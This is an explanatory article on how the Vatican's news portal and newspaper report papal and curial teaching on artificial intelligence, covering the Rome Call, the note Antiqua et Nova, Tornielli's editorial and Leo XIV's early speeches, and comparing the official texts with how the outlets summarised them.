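# Vatican News and L'Osservatore Romano on Artificial Intelligence

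## What the two outlets are and what authority their texts carry

Vatican News is the online news portal, and L'Osservatore Romano the daily newspaper, of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which the pope heads. The Holy See owns both and runs them through its Dicastery for Communication, the department that also runs Vatican Radio and the Press Office. The two outlets report what popes and Vatican offices say about artificial intelligence, including in the Rome Call for AI Ethics (a 2020 pledge), Antiqua et Nova (a 2025 doctrinal note), Magnifica Humanitas (a 2026 encyclical, or long teaching letter, by Pope Leo XIV), and many speeches, messages and interviews. On a single day they may publish a pope's exact words, a reporter's summary of them and an editor's opinion about them. Only the exact words commit the pope, and the official text is usually published elsewhere.

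### The newspaper and the portal

L'Osservatore Romano first appeared on 1 July 1861, a few months after the proclamation of the Kingdom of Italy. Papal troops had lost the battle of Castelfidardo the year before, and with it much of the pope's territorial power, and Catholic writers who had come to Rome to serve Pius IX wanted a paper that would defend him. The papal government already had an official bulletin, the Giornale di Roma, and Marcantonio Pacelli, the deputy interior minister, had planned a semi-official paper to argue alongside it. L'Osservatore Romano is much less combative now, but it is still semi-official, and the official publication is still a separate one.

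*L'Osservatore Romano* is now an Italian-language daily that comes out in the afternoon under the next day's date, which sometimes confuses people who cite it. The fullest inside account is *La comunicazione della Santa Sede*, which Andrea Tornielli wrote as editorial director of the Vatican media in the last months of Pope Francis's pontificate. He wants the daily to become a "weekly that comes out every day", with analysis in place of news, because the Vatican News portal now carries the news first. When he wrote, the weekly editions in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Polish were becoming monthly magazines. Readers who don't know Italian therefore get much less of the paper than of the portal.

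The Vatican News website went live as a trial version on 16 December 2017, the date on its launch text, *The most universal of team efforts* (2017). In Vatican News' *About us*, the portal's staff count its "adventure" from 27 June 2015, when Francis created its parent department, the Secretariat for Communication, which he renamed the Dicastery for Communication in 2018. SIR's *Vatican media* (2017) reports that Monsignor Dario Edoardo Viganò, the department's first prefect (its head), showed the site to an Italian Catholic news agency before the launch and stressed that it was "not yet definitive". Catholic News Service's *New Vatican news site ready to launch; multimedia plan explained* puts the starting team at 70 people working in six languages. Many people date the portal to 2018, which fits its next stage, as Tornielli counts it as the mainstay of the whole system from that year.

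The portal came out of a merger. *Dicastery for Communication*, the Holy See's official profile of the department, lists nine bodies that Francis combined, including the newspaper, the radio, the television centre, the Press Office and the publishing house. The separate titles survive, but Tornielli and his colleagues have set up shared desks by subject, so people who once wrote only for the newspaper now also write for the portal and make radio pieces, and vice versa. A story about AI that appears in both outlets may well be one desk's work published twice, in which case the second appearance is not independent confirmation.

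According to Tornielli, the system had 240 journalists from 69 countries, writing or broadcasting in 53 languages. The portal had 35 language sites and drew 215 million views in 2023. These are the department's own numbers. He also mentions that the same story can run under different headlines in different languages, because the editors know their readers' culture as well as their language. The emphasis of an English headline on AI may therefore be the English desk's choice, and Italian readers may have seen a different headline.

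### Who runs them

Tornielli and the newspaper's editor, Andrea Monda, were both appointed in a shake-up on 18 December 2018. Associated Press' *Pope shakes up Vatican communications operations* (2018) reports that Francis gave Tornielli, who covered the Vatican for the Turin daily La Stampa, a new post in charge of the editorial line of all Vatican media. Monda, a writer and professor, replaced Giovanni Maria Vian, who had edited the newspaper since 2007. Both men still hold those posts. Under Tornielli, Massimiliano Menichetti heads Vatican Radio and Vatican News, according to the list of office holders in the Holy See's *Dicastery for Communication*.

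On 2 June 2026 the pope appointed Maria Montserrat Alvarado as prefect of the department with effect from 1 November, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026). She succeeded Paolo Ruffini, whom Francis had made the first lay head of a dicastery in 2018. Her term is five years, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Appoints EWTN News President to Lead Vatican Communications Department*. She is the first woman other than a religious sister to head a dicastery and, at 39, the youngest prefect, according to OSV News' *Montse Alvarado prepares to step into Vatican communications prefect role Nov. 1* (2026).

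Alvarado came from EWTN News, the news arm of a large, generally conservative American Catholic broadcaster that also owns the Register. Winfield (2026), in *Pope introduces new communications chief who shows a more informal approach*, describes the office she inherited as one of the largest and costliest in the Holy See. Vatican financial officials have long complained about its budget and staffing, and journalists about slow answers or none. McLellan (2026), in *The Vatican communications revolution gets underway*, adds that observers saw the appointment as an attempt to bring in an American management style and loosen the Italian hold on the leadership. We cannot yet tell from this whether the coverage of AI will change. Alvarado told EWTN, "In no way am I imposing a vision", and described her task as carrying out the pope's.

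### The path of a papal text

A decision about AI from May 2026 followed the usual route. On 3 May Pope Leo received Cardinal Michael Czerny, prefect of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, and approved a commission through which seven Vatican bodies share information about their work on AI. Czerny recorded the decision in a *rescriptum ex audientia* dated 12 May. In this kind of document, an official writes down and signs what the pope has decided at a meeting with him.

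The Press Office published the decision on AI on 16 May in its bulletin, the daily release of papal texts, appointments and audiences. A single bulletin can cover unrelated matters. On 29 August 2026, the Holy See Press Office (2026) published a change to the law of the Eastern Catholic Churches on the same page as the pope's audiences and a Mass with a procession. The English version of the decision on AI is the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi regarding the establishment of the Inter-Dicasterial Commission* (2026). The Italian version, the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia SS.mi circa l’istituzione della Commissione Interdicasteriale sull’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), is numbered 0416 and ends with a note that Italian is the original language, so it is the text to consult if the English wording is disputed.

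De Carvalho (2026) then reported the news for Vatican News in *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*, giving the correct dates for both the document and its release. The newspaper Chicago Catholic reprinted her article with a photo caption that dates Leo's approval of the commission to 12 May, nine days too late. The error is small and easy to check against the bulletin.

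L'Osservatore Romano publishes next, in the afternoon, and can carry the text or commentary on it. The permanent copy of a papal text goes to vatican.va, the Holy See's institutional website, which is more an archive than a news site. Its homepage has offered nine languages since a 2025 redesign (Catholic World Report, *Vatican refreshes official website for first time in nearly 30 years*, 2025) and links to the Catechism, the codes of canon law and the Church's social teaching. Laws and the more important papal documents go last to the Acta Apostolicae Sedis, the official gazette since 1908.

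### Which text counts

Tornielli sorts this information into official and semi-official. He classes as official the Press Office bulletin, vatican.va, the newspaper's "Nostre Informazioni" ("Our Information") column and any laws it prints in full. The institution also speaks through notices under the heading "Santa Sede" ("Holy See"). Everything else in L'Osservatore Romano is journalism, as is all of Vatican News. In 2008, for example, the newspaper ran an article calling for a new debate on brain death in light of medical developments. An official spokesman answered that the author was giving a personal opinion and that the Church's position had not changed.

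The Holy See can own the newspaper without being bound by what is in it. Tornielli complains that diplomats around the world attribute articles in the Vatican media directly to the pope or to the Secretariat of State, the office that handles the Holy See's diplomacy. He calls these attributions plainly untrue.

Printing a text in L'Osservatore Romano changes its legal standing only when the newspaper is used to promulgate a law. Under canons 7 and 8 of the Holy See's *Code of Canon Law*, a Church law comes into being when the legislator promulgates it, that is, formally publishes it. Laws that bind the whole Church are normally promulgated in the Acta and take force three months after the date of that issue, but canon 8 allows another manner of promulgation in particular cases. Leo's law *Coniuncta Cura*, the Catholic Herald (2025) reported, took effect on promulgation in L'Osservatore Romano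 and was to enter the Acta afterwards. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) of 13 June ordered the same for the new statute of the commission for the protection of minors, with immediate effect. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum Ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) of 28 May contained a similar order for a rule on dismissals from monasteries. Popes presumably use the newspaper for speed, since it comes out daily. The decision on the AI commission contains no order to publish it there, and its text in the bulletin is official without one.

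A news report that a pope has changed a rule has less authority than it seems to until the text is published. The Catholic Herald (2026) recounts months of uncertainty over the government of Vatican City State, whose president was not a cardinal although the law required one. Critics pointed out that the supposed amendment to that law had never appeared in the Acta or in L'Osservatore Romano, and Leo had to issue a new law to correct the problem.

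For a text that is not a law, such as an encyclical, publication settles the wording, while its weight depends on other things. The Second Vatican Council, in its constitution Lumen Gentium (1964), told Catholics to judge a pope's intention from the kind of document, from how often he repeats a teaching and from the way he puts it. Applied to what a reader meets on AI, from the weightiest down, that gives roughly this order:

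| Kind of text | Whose words | Where to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical (Magnifica Humanitas) | The pope's, as teaching for the whole Church | Bulletin, vatican.va, then the Acta |
| Doctrinal note (Antiqua et Nova) | Vatican departments', with the pope's approval | Bulletin, vatican.va |
| Message | The pope's, in writing, for an occasion such as a conference or an annual day | Bulletin, vatican.va |
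| Address | The pope's, to a particular audience | Bulletin, vatican.va |
| Remarks to journalists | The pope's, usually unscripted | A transcript or recording, if there is one |
| Signed editorial | The journalist's | The outlet itself |
| Interview | Those of the person answering | The outlet that conducted it |

The order in the middle of the table is less settled than at the two ends. A doctrinal note ranks above a message because it sets out doctrine at length and with the pope's approval, while a message is written for an occasion. One could argue for the opposite order, since a message comes from the pope himself and a note from his departments. An interview's rank depends on who is answering. The pope's answers belong with his remarks to journalists, well above an editorial, while those of a cardinal or an engineer commit only the speaker. Francis gave many interviews without going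 through the department, and the Vatican media then circulated transcripts or summaries of them. The Rome Call is outside the order because it is a pledge that companies and institutions sign, not an act of papal teaching.

### The owner as the subject of the news

The obvious objection to both outlets is that they report mainly on their owner. Tornielli calls the pope "our publisher" and says that his journalists try to follow the line the pope has marked out. The department's stated purpose is to serve the Church's mission of evangelization. Its staff often receive documents in advance, which helps them publish quickly and gives them time to prepare summaries and interviews that explain a text as its drafters meant it. This coverage is useful for learning what the drafters meant, but it is a poor way to find out what is wrong with a document. The department also has a bad failure on its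 record. Viganò resigned in March 2018, a week after an international outcry over his mishandling of a letter from the retired Pope Benedict XVI.

This difficulty is greater than usual on AI because the Dicastery for Communication, the parent department of Vatican News, has a seat on the commission that Leo approved in May 2026. The commission's work includes policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See, so when Vatican News reports on those policies, it is covering rules that its own parent department is helping to shape.

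The best reply is that the documents are public, so anyone who suspects a Vatican News summary of softening a passage on AI can compare it with the text in the bulletin or on vatican.va. Most governments' and companies' press offices don't make that possible for every speech. Tornielli adds that his staff are journalists answerable for their own work, and that they cover news the Church would rather not have, including abuse.

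I find the reply convincing for what the outlets print and much weaker for what they leave out.

Readers cannot check a summary against a document that the Holy See has not released, or notice that a critic was not interviewed. Tornielli says the Vatican media publish unwelcome stories only after local church authorities have confirmed the facts. The timing therefore depends partly on the people the stories are about. Winfield describes the culture around the whole operation as generally secretive and defensive, with no place for the idea that the public has a right to know. Readers have to look to outside reporters for disagreement with the Holy See over AI, or for what happened before a text was published.

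## Up to 2024: Pope Francis, the Rome Call and the first coverage of AI

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short pledge about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics institute, promoted it and signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020 with four partners. The organisers' account, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), lists the first signers as Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano for the Italian government.

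### What the signers promised

The official text, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has three parts, on ethics, education and rights. Some of it is fairly concrete. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and automated systems must be able to give individuals information on the logic behind a decision. The signers call this a "duty of explanation", although they commit themselves only to considering some form of it. They also want new regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition. The text ends with six principles of about a line each:

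| Principle | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Build systems that people can, "in principle", explain |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit |
| Responsibility | Act responsibly and openly when designing or deploying a system |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it |
| Reliability | Make systems that work reliably |
| Security and privacy | Keep systems secure and respect users' privacy |

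The organisers give a plainer and stricter version on their website. Rome Call's *The call* requires that AI systems be "understandable to all" and that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. The first requirement is a large change, because an engineer may be able to explain a model to other engineers but not tell a patient why it flagged her scan. In *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, a report for Fortune on the day of the signing, Kahn (2020) pointed out that the official text doesn't specify whether the system's makers, its users or the people it affects must be able to understand the explanation.

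The Rome Call is not Church doctrine, so a Catholic who disagrees with it is not dissenting from any Church teaching. It is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not mention God, scripture or any pope, so a company can sign it without taking a position on the Catholic faith.

### The word "algor-ethics"

Pope Francis first used the word "algor-etica" on 14 November 2019, at a Vatican conference on protecting children online. In the Italian original of his speech, *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno “Promoting Digital Child Dignity”* (2019), he asked computer engineers to develop algorithms ethically and to promote this new field of ethics. He had just been talking about software that finds illegal images and removes them from the internet.

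Francis did not coin the word "algorethics". *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale*, an article on the Call in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, cites a 2018 book by Paolo Benanti with "algoretica" in its subtitle. Benanti is a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University. *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025) identifies him as an adviser to both Francis and Leo XIV.

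The meaning of "algor-ethics" soon widened. Pope Francis's *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (2020), an address Paglia read out on the day of the signing, describes it as a discipline for reviewing how people and technology fit together. The signers of the Call defined it as the ethical use of AI according to their six principles. By 2024 Francis was using it for the "ethical moderation" of algorithms. A reader who sees the word in a headline can infer little more than that the subject is ethics and AI.

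### Who has signed since, and who checks

The Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* describes a summit at the University of Notre Dame in October 2022, where eight universities signed the Rome Call. Cisco signed on 24 April 2024. The Church of England's most senior bishop also joined that spring, as Vatican News reported in *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* (2024). The organisers counted sixteen new signatories at a meeting of eleven world religions in Hiroshima in July 2024. Qualcomm (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had signed, and Salesforce signed in October. The organisers were still adding civil-society groups to the list of signatories in January 2026.

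Kahn noticed in 2020 that Google, Facebook and Amazon were missing from the Rome Call's signatories. When the organisers announced that Salesforce had signed, they named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of technology leaders that had already joined, but did not mention Google, Facebook or Amazon (Rome Call, 2025).

Nobody outside the signing organisations checks whether they comply. The Rome Call's *Join Us* asks new members to make concrete commitments, report on their own initiatives, promote the principles and publicise the Call. It says the organisers look for organisations whose policies are compatible with the Call, and it mentions no audit, deadline or penalty. La Civiltà Cattolica says that the Call is not a joint declaration, an agreement or a treaty, and that no one has the job of enforcing it. Signers may not yet meet all the recommendations when they sign, but they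 publicly accept responsibility for working towards them, even if that costs them money.

The arrangement is defensible because companies that would refuse inspection may still accept a public promise, which their employees and customers can then hold them to. But this works only if someone later asks what the company has done. Journalists, including those who work for the Holy See, are well placed to ask.

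In the week of the signing of the Rome Call, the Bambino Gesù children's hospital, which belongs to the Holy See, announced a collaboration with IBM on an AI project, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pontifical Academy for Life, tech companies call for ethical use of AI*. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft had recently won a Pentagon cloud contract and would be running many of the US military's workflows, including AI used in war fighting. He added that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud.

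### An anniversary story and its press release

The organisers of the Rome Call marked its first anniversary with a press release on 26 February 2021, *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards Artificial Intelligence* (Rome Call, 2021). FAO (2021) published nearly the same text that day. The next afternoon, Vatican News published *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document*, by an unnamed staff reporter (PAV is the Italian abbreviation for the Pontifical Academy for Life).

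Every quotation in the article is in the release. Most come from Paglia's statement, which the reporter cut into short pieces and linked with phrases such as "he went on to say". The article also quotes one passage each from the statements of Smith of Microsoft, Dario Gil of IBM and Qu of the FAO. The reporter added five subheadings, including "Growing awareness" and "New alliance", but no new facts. All four speakers represent organisations that had signed the Rome Call, and the article includes no critics or independent experts.

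The reporter wrote that the Call "seeks a commitment" to AI that is "transparent, inclusive, socially beneficial and accountable". These words are the press officers' description and do not appear in the official text, though readers could easily take them for the Call's own. The article also omits the Call's six principles, so readers new to the subject would not learn what the signers had promised.

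The reporter cut Gil's remarks about how proud IBM was to sign and about its governance framework, risk assessments and open-source toolkits, along with the FAO's claim that it already used ethical AI in its work. This was sensible editing because it removed advertising, but it also removed the release's only statements about what any signer was doing in practice. The reporter could have asked IBM for an example or an outside specialist for an opinion. The article kept Paglia's remark that the "family" of signatories had grown but, like the release, gave no number or names.

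The anniversary item was not the only Vatican News report to follow a press release closely, as newsrooms everywhere do on slow days. When Cisco signed the Rome Call in 2024, Vatican News (2024) closed its report with a long quotation on data sets, skills and governance that matches the Holy See Press Office release almost word for word. Both articles are accurate enough for a reader who wants to know what the organisers said. Kahn's report, written on the day of the original signing, is much more useful for deciding whether the pledge matters, because he set the companies' statements beside their contracts and the likely objections.

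### From a pledge to a treaty

Pope Francis was less trusting than the anniversary coverage suggests. In the address that Paglia read to an audience including the technology executives in February 2020, Francis warned that a few people know everything about the rest of us while we know nothing about them. He called the new technologies a gift from God, but said it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers. His remedy at the time was to create "intermediate social bodies", groups between the individual and the state that could speak for users and educators. He supported the Call as "an important step".

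In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, signed on 8 December 2023, Francis urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He repeated the appeal on 24 January in his message for World Communications Day, the Church's annual day on the media. That message also discussed faked images and recordings, of which he had been a target, and asked how the companies behind digital platforms could be held responsible for content as newspaper editors are. Benanti (2025), in an article for the Italian Catholic daily Avvenire, describes the message as a warning that AI was changing some of the foundations of civil life by changing information. The Portuguese translation of his article wrongly dates the message to January 2025.

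Companies join the Call voluntarily and report on themselves, whereas the laws that states pass to carry out a treaty they have joined also apply to companies that never signed a pledge. The demand for binding law also had more authority than the Call's voluntary principles, because the two messages were papal texts and the Call is not.

Francis still supported the pledge after demanding a treaty. The signers of the Call had themselves asked for new regulation in 2020, and Cisco joined them four months after the peace message. On 14 June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, Francis again praised the Call. He asked the leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He also told them that it was up to politics to create the conditions for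 good use of AI. He did not repeat his demand for a treaty, although he was speaking to heads of government who could have begun negotiating one.

### Two versions of the G7 speech

Francis told the leaders in Italian, "I have two versions here, the long one and the short one," and read the short one. The Press Office published both in the same bulletin, Pope Francis's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The bulletin gives the full prepared text in eight languages, including English. The delivered speech is in Italian on the last four of the 53 pages, with a note that it is a working transcript.

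Most of what Francis skipped when he spoke to the leaders was his account of how AI works. In the skipped passages, he explains that algorithms are neither objective nor neutral and can examine only what someone has put into numbers. He gives the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the sentence at home. The program predicts the risk of another crime from data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit, so it can carry the prejudices in those data into the decision. He also argues that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, is really "reinforcing", because it repackages what it finds and treats the most repeated ideas as the soundest.

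Francis kept the main conclusions, including the weapons ban and the principle that decisions must stay with human beings. He also improvised, recommending *Lord of the World*, an English novel from the early 1900s about a future without politics, and quoting an earlier pope's description of politics as the highest form of charity. The transcribers recorded that he mistakenly said "democratic" where his text had "technocratic paradigm", his term for a way of thinking that puts technical power first.

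The prepared and delivered versions of the speech are easy to confuse. The Italian page on the Holy See's website, Pope Francis's *Papa Francesco partecipa alla sessione del G7 sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), prints the full prepared text and only links to the delivered version. Even Benanti, who knows the subject well, writes that Francis in his speech described AI as a tool that can adapt by itself to its task and make choices independently of people. That passage is in the prepared text, but Francis did not read it out. Journalists working in English had another reason to use the prepared text, because only it had an official translation. In news reports, remarks to the G7 about prisoners or "reinforcing" AI come from the prepared text, while mentions of the novel come from the speech he delivered.

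## 2025: the note Antiqua et Nova and Pope Leo XIV's first months

Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, released *Antiqua et nova* (Latin for "old and new"), a doctrinal note on AI, on 28 January 2025. Pope Francis had approved it two weeks earlier. The note has 117 paragraphs and more than 200 footnotes. It is intended mainly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for a wider audience. Many of the footnotes cite L'Osservatore Romano for Francis's latest speeches, presumably because the official gazette had not yet printed them.

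The doctrine department usually issues a note to correct an error or to restate a truth it thinks is under threat. *AI and the Vatican*, an article on a website about religion and science, points out that *Antiqua et Nova* has a different purpose. America, a Jesuit magazine, described the note as "breaking little new ground" but useful for gathering older and newer Church teaching in one place.

### The argument of the note

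Antiqua et Nova mainly argues that people use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Engineers call a machine intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. In a human being, the note argues, intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, it says human intelligence has two sides, a direct grasp of truth and step-by-step reasoning. Human intelligence also depends on having a body, grows through relationships and is open to truth, ultimately to God. AI has no body and learns from recorded data, so on this view it is a product of human intelligence and not another kind of it.

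Antiqua et Nova gives a moral reason for not reducing intelligence to the ability to perform tasks. If people accept that definition, they may start to value one another by performance, and then an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a frail old person would seem to be worth less. The note holds that human dignity comes from God and does not depend on any skill.

*Antiqua et Nova* says that only a human being is a moral agent, so people who use AI to make decisions must answer for them, and someone must be accountable at every stage. The note acknowledges that this is difficult in practice, because deep neural networks (the layered software behind most current AI) make it hard to trace how a system reached its result. On work, it accepts that AI may create jobs and take over dull tasks, but warns that AI can also deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and make them keep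 pace with machines. It says that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work.

*Antiqua et Nova* repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and adds its own argument that they make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war is a last resort.

Antiqua et Nova discusses idolatry near its end. Some people look to AI for meaning, and the note says it may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. The note argues that anyone who treats AI as a being greater than humanity is really worshipping humanity, because human beings made it.

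### Artificial general intelligence and existential risk

*Antiqua et Nova* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any task that a human mind can do, as hypothetical. It reports that many researchers want to build AGI, that some expect it to lead to "superintelligence", and that others fear it could eclipse the human person. The note does not say whether or when AGI will arrive, but a footnote states that a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

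*Antiqua et Nova* describes the AI systems of the time as "narrow AI", designed for limited functions such as translating, classifying images or answering questions. That description was already out of date in January 2025, when a single chatbot could do all three.

Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk briefly, in its treatment of warfare. It says that "some AI researchers" worry that machines able to kill could come to threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and that the danger "demands serious attention". The next paragraph calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". Several dozen paragraphs away, the note concedes that human control may weaken as AI systems learn more independently, but it does not connect this with the survival of humanity.

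The Vatican media's own news report got this passage wrong. According to the copy in Independent Catholic News' *New Vatican document examines potential and risks of AI*, Francis wanted autonomous weapons banned because they pose "an 'existential risk'". *Antiqua et Nova* attributes that fear to researchers, and says Francis was concerned because the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) contains the same mistake, so readers of either report could think Francis had adopted the researchers' position.

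The Vatican report also omits AGI and idolatry, although it quotes the warning, from the passage on idols, that humanity may become "enslaved to its own work". *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), from the independent Catholic magazine Inside the Vatican, presents idolatry as the document's main point.

### Tornielli's editorial

Ten days after the note's release, L'Osservatore Romano's English edition printed *AI*, an editorial by Tornielli (2025), the editorial director of the Vatican media. It summarises the note in about 600 words. The editorial represents only his views, but it is much easier to read than the note's 117 paragraphs. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the note.

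| Subject | The note | The editorial |
|---|---|---|
| The name | The word "intelligence" can mislead (35) | The name is misleading "first and foremost" |
| Thinking | AI can perform tasks but not think (12); a footnote allows "calculative thinking" | AI "does not think" and "is not capable of thinking" |
| Creativity | AI often rivals or surpasses human speed and skill in making texts and images (3) | AI has no "genuinely intuitive and creative capacity" |
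| Moral discernment | AI "cannot currently replicate" it (32) | AI is "unable to replicate" it |
| Responsibility | It stays with people, at every stage (44) | The same |
| Work | AI should not increasingly replace it (70) | The same |
| Weapons | No machine should choose to kill (100) | The same, with a remark on current wars |
| AGI and existential risk | Discussed briefly (9, 101–104) | Absent |
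| Idolatry | A grave danger (104–107) | Absent |

Tornielli summarizes the note's ethics accurately, including the rule that both the aims and the means of an AI system need moral scrutiny, the warning against using AI for social control, and Francis's phrase "wisdom of the heart". He adds that AI-driven weapons have already caused devastation in current conflicts, whereas *Antiqua et Nova* discusses what such weapons might do.

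Tornielli's changes to the account of AI matter more. Antiqua et Nova compares human intelligence with "current AI systems" and describes what AI cannot "currently" do. Tornielli drops both qualifications, which turns a description of the technology in early 2025 into a statement about what AI is. The note gives him some support, since it calls the understanding of meaning and creativity "distinctly human". But a footnote adds that these capacities need a "personal subjectivity", an inner point of view, "for their full realization". That leaves open the possibility that a machine could have them in part, which Tornielli's version rules out.

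The omissions all make AI look more ordinary. The editorial presents AI as a tool that people may use well or badly, and doesn't mention that the Vatican had noted the concerns of researchers who fear for humanity's survival. The editorialist had to cut something from so short a piece, and he may have judged AGI too speculative for a newspaper. It is harder to see why he cut idolatry, the most religious part of the note and the part least likely to appear in other newspapers.

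Scholars outside the Vatican also noticed how much of the note is about human nature. In his paper *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, reads the note as a work of both social ethics and anthropology, in the sense of an account of what a human being is. He places it within a discussion among popes and Vatican offices that had been going on for several years. A reviewer in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, complained that the world's media had concentrated on the call for oversight and regulation, although much of the text is about what AI means for our idea of the human person. Tornielli does well by that standard, because he discusses what intelligence is before he turns to the rules.

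### Does AI think?

Tornielli writes that AI lacks a genuinely intuitive and creative capacity. This could be a claim about the nature of thought or about what AI can do, and the evidence bears very differently on each.

If Tornielli means the nature of thought, the question is whether anything in the machine understands what it produces, or whether there is only a process that gives correct results. The machine's performance cannot settle this. Antiqua et Nova says as much in its footnote on AGI, which holds that even a machine that did everything a person does would still be merely functional. This position is consistent, but it means that performance is not evidence either way, so Tornielli cannot support his view by pointing to a chatbot's mistakes.

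Antiqua et Nova opposes functionalism, the view that anything that does what a mind does is a mind, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Functionalists can ask how we know that other people think, if not from what they say and do. The note's best answer is that we share a bodily life with other people, which includes its examples of illness, reconciliation and sunsets. This gives us a reason to credit them with an inner life like ours, a reason we do not have with a machine. The argument depends on whether understanding requires such a life, and neither the note nor the editorial can prove that it does to someone who does not already share its view of the person.

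If Tornielli means ability, he is claiming that AI cannot find a good new idea. AI's results in mathematics since he wrote are strong evidence against this. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the models could not just repeat published answers.

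AI has also produced results that were new to mathematicians. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best ones. The company used it to find a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. In 2026 AI models solved open mathematical problems. These results are also evidence against Francis's suggestion, in his prepared text for the G7, that generative AI only repackages what it finds, since a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has written.

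People chose the problems, and the models learned from centuries of human mathematics, but the same objection would apply to most doctoral students, and nobody denies that they can be creative. A better objection is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can often check an answer automatically. No such check exists for a moral decision, so these results are little evidence against Tornielli's separate claim that AI cannot replicate moral discernment. His sentence about creativity is false if it describes what AI can do. If it is about the nature of thought, it is a philosophical position that he asserts without argument.

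### Leo explains his name

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. Two days later, in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (Leo XIV, 2025), he told them he had chosen the name mainly because Leo XIII's encyclical Rerum Novarum addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that challenge "human dignity, justice and labour".

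Merlo reported the speech for Vatican News. The Ghanaian site Catholic Trends reposted her article as *Pope Leo XIV to Cardinals* (2025). The headline continues "Church must respond to digital revolution", though Leo had not used the phrase "digital revolution". Merlo's wording also differs from the official English throughout, presumably because she translated from Italian herself. Her quotation stops just before the words about dignity, justice and labour, so readers learned that the pope had AI in mind but not which harms he had named.

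L'Osservatore Romano's English edition took the opposite approach on 16 May, printing the whole speech under the title *Christ our Hope* (2025). The one-sentence introduction mentions Francis and Leo XIII but not AI. On 6 June, the edition also printed Leo XIV's *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Members of the Media* (2025), from 12 May, in which he said that AI's "immense potential" requires responsibility and discernment.

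### Young people and medicine

Leo's first full text on AI, published on 20 June, was a message to a Rome conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) worried about what AI might do to children's "intellectual and neurological development". He said young people need help to mature, including an "intergenerational apprenticeship", and that access to data is not intelligence. He cited *Antiqua et Nova* three times, making its account of intelligence part of his own teaching within weeks of his election.

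*Pope Leo* (Lubov, 2025), a Vatican News report reposted by a Catholic site in Jordan, quotes nearly the whole message under a headline about children. Lubov credits Francis with the remark that AI is above all a tool. But she never mentions *Antiqua et Nova*, so the note's definition of intelligence reads as Leo's own. She also omits that Leo was quoting Francis when he spoke of an "eclipse" of the sense of what is human. A reader could easily think Leo's ideas were new, when they mostly continued Francis's.

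Emphasizing children was reasonable, and AP (2025) did so too. Catholic News Service's *Pope* led instead with the difference between intelligence and data.

Leo continued to speak about young people that autumn. In November he told them that filters and guidelines "cannot make choices for you" (Fortune, 2025). *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that he similarly told adults that restrictions will fail without daily education by people trained to give it.

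Leo XIV sent a message on medicine to a congress of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the institute behind the Rome Call, and the Press Office published it in full on 10 November. In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*, Leo XIV (2025) compared the new technology with the Industrial Revolution but called it "more pervasive", because people now talk to machines as if they were conversation partners. He warned of the damage that technology and medical research can do when they serve "antihuman ideologies", and of the large economic interests involved. He wrote that devices must never detract from the relationship between patients and those who care for them.

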